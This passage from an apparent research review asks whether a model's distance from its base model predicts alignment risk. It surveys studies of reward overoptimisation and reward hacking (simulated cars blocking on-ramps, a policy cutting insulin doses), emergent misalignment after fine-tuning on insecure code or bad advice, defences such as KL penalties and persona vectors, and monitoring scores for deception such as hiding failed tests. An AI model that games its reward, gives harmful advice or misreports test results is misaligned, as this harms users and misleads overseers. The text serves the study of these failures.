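In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

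Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models and performed worse. IPO, one of the three methods, kept the distance smaller and over-optimised less.

A tight limit on divergence also had a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues found that a summary's length explained more of the change in its log-probability in models that stayed closer to the reference. They suspect that a tightly limited model relies on the simplest feature that separates good examples from bad ones, which in this case was length.

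How far a model can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model reply quality as a bell curve with standard deviation σ and prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part comes from solving the m²/2 rule for m. The other part reflects the limited number of good replies that the data can identify. Past that limit, a larger budget can't help and may let the model exploit errors.

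They recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 6.2 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best achievable gold reward followed the predicted curve with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) between 0.95 and 0.99. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled replies instead of training a model, so they leave out the wasted movement that Gao and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning.

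None of these studies scored honesty or restraint. A gold reward model stands in for what raters prefer, and Gao and colleagues point out that raters may choose a reply that only appears to do what they want. If the gold model shares that weakness, a model that learns to exploit it will still appear to improve. Conversely, a model that pads its answers loses gold reward, but padding isn't a moral failing. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

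### Measuring where actions lead

All of these distances compare the probabilities of replies. When an agent acts over many steps, like the driver near the cliff, they can miss a large change in where its actions lead. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there.

"Correlated Proxies" defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations a reference policy normally encounters and the actions it takes in them. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive in ordinary ways. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves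 freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never get home.

If r is the correlation under the reference policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of situations and actions. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same proxy gain is more trustworthy when the policy stayed closer to familiar situations, which is a version of the indicator claim with a proof behind it. It does require a proxy that was good to begin with.

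They tested penalties based on this idea in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | χ² over situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
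| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The difference was clearest in the glucose task. The proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less each time. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the simulated patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions couldn't both prevent this and improve on the reference policy. The penalty on situations brought the score close to the −43.4 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward.

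Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Their method also needs a second network, trained to tell which of the two policies a situation came from, because nobody can calculate the divergence directly.

For chat, the advantage was small, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. A single reply to a prompt counts as one action with no later situations, so the only change there was from KL to χ². Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter more once developers trained language models to use tools or hold long conversations. For a model that uses tools, the relevant distance would cover the files it changes and the accounts it gains control of, as well as the text of its commands.

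### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld and colleagues found an even simpler relationship for forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and coding, and tested the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

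At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills. Those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in other skills. On the science task, starting with a larger Qwen model, up to 14 billion parameters, didn't improve the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills under supervised fine-tuning.

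To find out why, they built a toy version they could train hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits. The digit labels only had to match on even or odd, so labelling a "4" as an "8" counted as correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone and watched its accuracy on clothing fall.

Forward KL, measured on the new task, predicted this loss with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL and 0.80 for total variation. It was lower for three measures of weight change (0.34 to 0.58) and two measures of activation change (0.52 and 0.55). In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but it could also have other causes.

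### The oracle test

Even a correlation this strong could have come from another difference between the two training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore worked out which set of correct labels would move the toy network least, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning.

If the network gives each of the five even digits 18% on a picture of a "4", and each odd digit 2%, the closest fully correct distribution gives each even digit 20%, which is 0.11 nats away in reverse KL. Always answering "0" for even numbers is equally correct but 1.7 nats away. Forgetting depended more on which outputs the network learned than on the training algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on the closest labels preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. In a further check, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting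 than the reinforcement learning had.

Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it trains the model on its own attempts. If you sample replies and keep only the correct ones, those replies keep their relative probabilities. The resulting policy has the smallest reverse KL from the original of all policies that are always correct. If the original model is correct with probability p, this reverse KL is −log p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated reinforcement learning steps approach the closest solution, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't strictly satisfy.

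They also checked whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still kept the model close to its base and caused little forgetting. An offline method that penalised wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

The −log p formula makes it harder to use distance as a warning sign, because a model that learns to do very hard things must move a long way on them even if it learns nothing bad. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has to move at least 3 nats on that problem to solve it every time. If it starts out solving the problem one time in a billion, the minimum is 20.7 nats.

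### How far the forgetting law reaches

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses KL divergence on the old task. Measuring divergence on the new task is convenient, because nobody can list all of a model's old skills, but staying close on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of data are similar enough. For example, a model could stay close to its starting point on chemistry questions but completely change how it handles a request to delete someone's files.

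*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship on two larger instruct models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Among models trained on invented news stories, those with a larger KL divergence tended to forget more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.54. Among models trained on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation was based on only six models, too few to distinguish any of them from zero, so the result is more a failure to confirm the law than a refutation of it.

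Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) dispute the explanation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small "student" models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers, and varied whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. This choice had little effect on forgetting, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a large effect. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at five times that rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

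This is consistent with the link between KL divergence and forgetting, because larger updates may move a model further from the base model. Both kinds of student were also learning to match the same teacher, whereas supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can reach quite different solutions. But the result suggests that careful supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than its reputation suggests. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of forgetting used a fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate based only on performance on the new task.

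The benchmarks also barely test whether a model follows norms such as honesty. TruthfulQA comes closest to a test of honesty among Shenfeld and colleagues' six, and it checks whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. A model that faithfully imitated human text would repeat some of them, so a good score partly reflects a departure from what people write. A model could keep its scores on all six benchmarks and still start lying about whether its code had passed the tests.

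It is also unclear whether the models were losing anything that came from pretraining, since the starting language models had all been through post-training. The study of news stories and biomedical documents compared each instruct model with its base model and found that fine-tuning did the most harm to the skills that post-training had improved. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27.4 on hard mathematics as a base model, 49.9 as an instruct model, and 24.5 after fine-tuning on the news stories. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 56.5 to 47.4 during post-training, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 53.9.

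These scores fit the earlier concern that a model moving away from its instruct version may be moving back towards its base model, but similar scores don't prove that its probabilities have moved closer to the base model's.

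## Does distance predict broad misalignment after fine-tuning?

Distance is an unreliable predictor of broad misalignment. A model trained on bad data tends to become more misaligned the more it learns, and a penalty on KL divergence can prevent most of this misalignment. But the penalty can also block harmless learning, and other defences prevent misalignment while still letting the model learn the task.

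The evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, the most direct test available of whether divergence from the base model indicates alignment risk. Researchers measure harmful behaviour itself in these experiments, whereas those on over-optimisation and forgetting measured lost reward and lost skills. They can also fine-tune one copy of a model on bad replies and another on good replies to the same prompts, which shows how much of the change comes from the bad replies.

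Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites misaligned answers at a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

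### Learning more, or going back?

Nearly all of these experiments start from an instruct model, so the fine-tuning that made a model misaligned might have moved it in a new direction or back towards its base model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made one of the few comparisons with the base model itself. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistants on different narrow datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice and the most downvoted answers on a chemistry forum. They then compared the harmlessness of the base model's and the fine-tuned models' replies to each question.

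The scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, both on 1,414 ordinary user questions and on 320 questions about harmful subjects. That accounts for about 9% of the variation. On the harmful subjects, all seven fine-tuned models differed significantly from the base model, so they had not simply reverted to it. Even the weak correlation may not be due to the base model, since some questions are more likely to get a harmful reply from any model.

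Within a single training set-up, misalignment in most cases rose roughly logarithmically as the model's loss on the bad data fell. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, but none made the model meaningfully better behaved in general when it had learned risky financial advice equally well. Distance from the base model might have worked as a warning sign here, although they tracked training loss and not KL divergence.

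### Penalising distance

David Kaczér and colleagues tested whether limiting distance prevents broad misalignment, in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly bad replies: insecure code, and legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices.

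For the KL penalty, they trained the model to minimise

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × KL divergence from the original instruct model,

and measured the divergence on the training text itself. A second defence penalised the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. A third left distance alone and mixed in 5% extra examples of good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that several deliberately misaligned models found much harder to predict than the original model did.

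They tested each model on 24 general prompts (eight questions, each in three formats) and on held-out questions from the training subject. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. In separate runs, they tried to teach the model arithmetic with swapped operators, so that "+" might mean "×". The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies for the legal and medical runs, and the percentage of correct answers on the simplest version of the swapped arithmetic.

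| Defence | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Activation penalty | 26.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Selected good examples | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 |

Across all four datasets, the KL penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92%, but bad behaviour on the training subject by only 31% to 62%. The penalty therefore didn't just slow all learning equally. Slower learning could still explain the gap if broad misalignment appears only once a model has learned enough of the narrow behaviour. Each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues report a similar pattern for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

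The result supports a limited form of the anchor claim, that a model forced to stay close to a well-behaved assistant keeps much of its good behaviour. It doesn't show that distance would indicate whether an unpenalised model had become misaligned, and the arithmetic results suggest that it often wouldn't. Learning that "+" means "×" is harmless, but it requires a large change in the model's probabilities, so the penalty prevented it completely.

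The model can still learn some unfamiliar tasks under the penalty. On a set of reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model's exact-match rate was 0%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. One possible reason is that the correct answers are phrases from the passage, to which the original model may already have given a fairly high probability. Swapped arithmetic instead makes the model give answers it has learned to treat as wrong.

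The results with the extra good examples show more clearly that a model can learn bad advice in one area without misbehaving much elsewhere. The model trained with them learned the bad legal advice almost as thoroughly as the undefended model, so it had presumably moved about as far from the base model on legal questions, but it misbehaved on only 0.8% of general replies.

The activation penalty is harder to interpret. It barely changed what the model learned on the training subject either, so it may have been too weak to keep the activations close to the base model's. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that activation distance is irrelevant to misalignment.

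### Choosing where to measure

The KL penalty in those runs applied to the bad training examples. Researchers who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice instead applied it to about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. This let the model diverge from the original on medical questions but kept it close elsewhere. It gave a better trade-off between learning the medical task and staying aligned than several more elaborate methods did.

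The KL penalty also worked better than adding the same 300 examples to the training data. Adding an example trains the model to reproduce one reply. The penalty preserves more of the original behaviour because it compares all the probabilities with those of the original model. Some of the 300 replies were also not especially good, because they came from a dataset that only ranked them above worse alternatives. This affects the penalty less, because its target is the original model's probabilities.

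This is close to what we would expect from Springer and colleagues' algebra, which ties the loss of a skill to divergence on the prompts that test it. For example, KL divergence on legal questions can't show whether a model still refuses to help with violence.

The prompts also have to be close to the behaviour at risk. In another experiment, the same researchers taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data proposed an answer, it was correct, so the assistant always agreed. The fine-tuned model went on to agree with wrong answers, both in mathematics and in other subjects. Examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities didn't prevent this on greatest-common-divisor problems; only examples of corrections on the same kind of problem did.

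Emergent misalignment can appear on only a narrow set of prompts, so tests that use harmless questions and tests that use harmful requests can't replace each other. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) induced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but the researchers saw no strong signal on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests. Springer and colleagues did find more compliance with harmful requests after training smaller models on risky financial advice.

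### Direction in the weights

Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model needs a smaller weight update to become generally misaligned than to misbehave only on the training subject. The generally misaligned solution was also more stable. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine could therefore be further from its starting point than one that gives bad advice about everything, and ranking the two by weight distance would wrongly suggest that the first is more broadly misaligned.

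The reason size says so little is that models are far more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. Springer and colleagues use a standard approximation for small changes. If Δθ is the change in the weights, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's replies to those prompts change when its weights move in a given direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. Changing the first by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Changing the second by 0.1 produces only 0.00005 nats, so two changes of the same length can differ in effect by a factor of 10,000.

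Springer and colleagues found the sensitive directions for safety by estimating F from 100 safe replies. For each fine-tuned model, they then calculated an overlap score, which is large when the weight change lies along those directions. They tested seven datasets on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and measured harmfulness with 520 dangerous requests.

When training updated all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the risky datasets from the benign ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored much like openly harmful data, while dialogue summaries and mathematics problems scored far lower. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions, selected for their harmful effect using a method from an earlier study. Training on them made the model more harmful, but their overlap score was similar to those of the benign datasets.

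With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harm clearly. This is a serious limitation because most experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new directions that a matrix calculated from the original model doesn't capture well.

They also prove that a low score early in training can be misleading. Even if training starts at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the resulting damage initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a run could look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

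Rao and colleagues found that a sudden change of direction during training didn't coincide with the change in misalignment. They compared the LoRA weights at each step with those five steps before and after, using a measure that is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they turn back on themselves. The measure spiked at around step 200 in the first phase of training, but misalignment changed at a different time. The weights kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

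### Directions for character traits

Directions in a model's activations have been better predictors than distance. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference between its activations as a "persona vector" for that trait. These vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. Adding a vector to a model's activations strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

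Using the vectors during training can also limit misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues calculated an "evil" vector from the model's replies under evil and helpful instructions, and added it to the activations while the model trained on bad data. Because the vector already supplied the evil character, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it. General misalignment fell to 1.0% after training on legal data and 0.2% after training on medical data.

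Unlike the KL penalty, this didn't stop the model from learning swapped arithmetic, on which it scored between 32% and 39%. Blocking one direction still allowed a large harmless change. But the method suppressed bad advice on legal questions as well as general ones, and it worked badly with reinforcement learning. With the vector at full strength, a smaller Qwen model's score on school mathematics fell from 66% to 38%, when it should have risen to 91%.

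Nadaf provides stronger evidence that a few directions can matter more than total change. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and the other cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the activations came from how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. These sets of directions overlapped across subjects about 657 times as much as random sets would.

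Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of replies to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

This result comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may represent more than general misalignment. Still, a measure of total activation distance would give these few directions no special weight.

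*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early checkpoints of OLMo 3's base model could still steer the finished assistant. A developer might therefore be able to define a trait direction before post-training and follow it through every later stage. That would come closer to testing whether divergence from the base model indicates alignment risk than measurements from an assistant do.

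*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* finds that the change can also be concentrated in a few components. Three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They shared three of the five attention heads that moved each model most towards misalignment. An attention head is a part of the network that moves information between tokens. Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model. Restoring random heads in the same layers instead resulted in 55.3% misalignment. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where restoring the top five heads cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9%.

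A misalignment direction that works for one fine-tuned model can fail for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction improved its behavior, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it made its behavior significantly worse. A developer who monitored the medical model with the insecure-code direction could have mistaken a harmful change for an improvement.

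### A single score for misalignment

So far, "misalignment" has mostly meant the share of replies that a judge considers bad. Domingues and colleagues checked how much this measure misses. They fine-tuned eight open-weight instruct models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours in each of the 104 resulting models. They also scored every model on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected.

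To compare behaviours that start at different rates, they divide each increase by the largest increase possible:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If deceptive replies rise from 60% to 80%, for example, the shift is 0.5.

The eight-question rate correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84), but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one set of bad mathematics data also produced a rate of zero but shifted deception by 0.31.

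A distance measure could therefore predict the usual eight-question misalignment rate but fail to predict deception. A measure that does predict deception could look useless in a study that measures only the eight-question rate.

The models also varied widely under the same training recipe. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and size didn't explain the ranking. Qwen3.8-27B's training converged normally, but its rate of misaligned replies only rose from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture may limit LoRA's influence, since their version of LoRA adjusted attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Without a measurement of the model's distance from its base, we can't tell whether it moved less than the others or moved just as far in a harmless direction.

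Rao and colleagues show that a superficial difference in the data can easily distort these experiments. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on good financial advice, then on the risky advice again. The good advice initially seemed very effective, because about 40 examples removed most of the misalignment and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The good replies were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Emergent misalignment still occurred with this control, but much of the apparent resistance to it disappeared. Reply length also affects KL divergence for whole replies, so comparing long good replies with short bad ones could easily confound the effects of length and misconduct.

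### What harmless training does

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a warning measure needs to account for the change that harmless training would cause, as Nadaf's results clearly show. For a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of a misaligned and an aligned answer and calculated how the first training step would change the gap between them.

The first step on insecure code and the first step on ordinary chat both favoured the misaligned answers. Cosine similarity with the direction favouring those answers was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. Anyone who looked only at the insecure code would have seen a similarity thousands of times larger than chance and might have attributed it to the security flaws.

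The difference appeared only when Nadaf compared the same code in two settings, once as a reply to an ordinary request and once as teaching material for a security course. The ordinary version favoured misaligned answers more, by about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. This did not lead to more misaligned behaviour in the model Nadaf tested. After training on the ordinary versions, it gave misaligned replies 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational versions.

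A matched control can also show which of several measures responds specifically to bad data. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four large models, including GPT-4o, to answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing different characters. They measured how much the answers varied between characters and how consistent each character's answers were. After training on insecure code, variation between characters rose by 55% on average and consistency fell by 65%.

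Training on secure code left the variation between characters near its original level but reduced consistency somewhat. A fall in consistency could therefore come partly from fine-tuning on code, secure or not. The rise in variation was a more specific sign of the harmful data.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turn this idea into a numerical threshold. They measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions each, and sampled 20 answers per question. With that much data, a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant even though it hardly matters in practice. So they also fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of factual questions, on subjects such as astronomy and music theory. A change counted as misalignment only if it was statistically significant and exceeded

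threshold = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after harmless training. They chose K separately for each model, so that on average no more than 5% of the results from held-out harmless datasets would count as misalignment.

Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 4. The threshold is then 3 points. A rise of 2 points wouldn't count for this model, but it might for one whose sycophancy changes less under harmless training. In the main test set, 95 of 426 combinations of model, dataset and misbehaviour passed both tests.

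Training on harmless data may itself make a model less safe. In one setting in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a safety-trained model complied with 83% of harmful requests after training on 100 random examples of ordinary instructions. Choosing examples that conflicted less with its safety training reduced this to 54%. If developers built a baseline from such runs, they would count a serious loss of refusals as normal. They therefore need to check the benign models for misbehaviour before using them to set a threshold.

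### Forecasts without a distance

Developers can predict some misalignment before fine-tuning, when there is no distance to measure yet. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster for their test set from four pieces of information: how often each misbehaviour had appeared in earlier runs, how strongly the training data encouraged it, how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and how often the model already misbehaved. An AI agent read samples of the data to judge how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour.

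The forecaster scored 0.801 on new models and datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Given one case that became misaligned and one that didn't, it would give the misaligned case a higher probability of misalignment about 80% of the time. The model's existing rate of misbehaviour alone was almost useless, scoring 0.410. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or misbehaviour.

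Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may not transfer to open-ended conversation. When they used the same signals to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary chat dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In longer simulated conversations, the improvement was too small to confirm.

Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning on the bad data also partly predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's replies will be. They recorded the activations of the original instruct model and the base model on each test question. A simple statistical model using either set of activations accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. Such predictions could help developers choose test questions that are more likely to reveal a problem.

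Distance becomes available only after some training, when developers can also test behaviour directly. It would therefore be most useful where those tests are weak, such as when misconduct is rare or a model can recognise a test. For that purpose, developers could combine a trait direction with a benign baseline. On prompts that offer a real opportunity for the misconduct in question, they would calculate

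warning score = (v · δ − μ) / σ,

where δ is the change in activations, v is the trait direction, and μ and σ come from the same measurement on harmless fine-tunes of similar length and type.

Suppose harmless training moves a model 0.2 along a deception direction on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that has learned to answer in French moves far from the base model overall but only 0.25 along that direction, so its score, measured in standard deviations above the harmless average, is 0.5. A model that has learned to hide failed tests scores 7, because it moves 0.9 along the direction despite moving very little overall.

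Nobody can calculate this score for a kind of misconduct they haven't thought of, and a direction taken from the wrong example can point the wrong way. Total distance on the relevant prompts could still serve as a backup. If a model has moved much further there than its benign counterparts, and no known direction explains the change, developers have reason to investigate.

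## Do base models behave like people?

In most direct comparisons, base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions do, especially where people disagree or react to each other over several rounds. But a base model resembles a crowd more than a single person, and post-training removes some behaviour that people disapprove of.

"Behaving like people" can mean predicting what people write, producing text whose statistics match theirs, or having a person's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways. Suppose half the residents of a town would always return a lost wallet and the other half would always keep it. A good predictor gives each outcome a 50% probability. A model that returns wallets at random half the time matches the town's statistics, but it doesn't behave like any resident, because each resident is consistent. The anchor claim requires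 the model to have something like a resident's dispositions, preferably those of a resident who returns wallets.

### Prediction and imitation

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting people is different from being a person, and harder. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply 1,009 by 2,003, but a model that has read as far as "2,021,027" must factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists write up their results after running the experiment, while the model has to guess the results from the text before them.

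Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes can play you convincingly without being error-prone herself. A model that reproduces human mistakes could therefore work very differently from a person, and Yudkowsky says it would be surprising if it thought as people do.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with language models at predicting the next token. Sixty participants read passages from the web, guessing each next token, and were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant, and seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than average. The gap was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people find word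 fragments hard to guess. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better because they store more general knowledge than people do.

A perfect predictor would write text with exactly the statistics of human writing, because it would draw each token with the right probability. So predicting text better than people do doesn't make a model's own text less human. Real models fall short partly because they learn from human text but then have to continue their own. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives the example of an early ChatGPT writing chess commentary. The model wrongly states that the queen was captured. Chess books don't make that mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike those it learned from, and its moves end up as nonsense.

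Other commenters dispute the comparison between the two tasks, arguing that human brains also try to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report, and that this task isn't limited to human ability either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that a person is a predictor of sensations at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the idea that a model trained on human text can't learn abilities people lack. That narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how similar the two kinds of mind are.

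Some commenters prefer to call a base model a simulator. On this view, the network has learned how text tends to develop, and it produces characters the way a weather simulation produces storms. The characters could then have human dispositions even if the network has none.

The most important reply for safety is that outputs can be human-like whatever produces them. One commenter, who works in biology, accepts that "predictor" is literally correct but finds "imitator" a better guide to what a model will do. For example, we would expect an imitator to struggle with an odd variation on an obscure algorithm, because few people have written anything like it. If the model always stays in character, we see only the character's conduct. But post-training can reward the model for doing things the character couldn't do, and we can't infer much about how it would behave then from its good performance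 as a kind person.

### Games and psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one task, people pressed a key to indicate whether a word existed, and one participant wrongly answered that "seaplane" didn't. Binz and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to the participants' responses, including their mistakes.

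Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model matched people better than its post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruct models and 0.14 for reasoning models, which are small effects by psychology's usual standards. The gap may be growing. For instruct models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at matching people.

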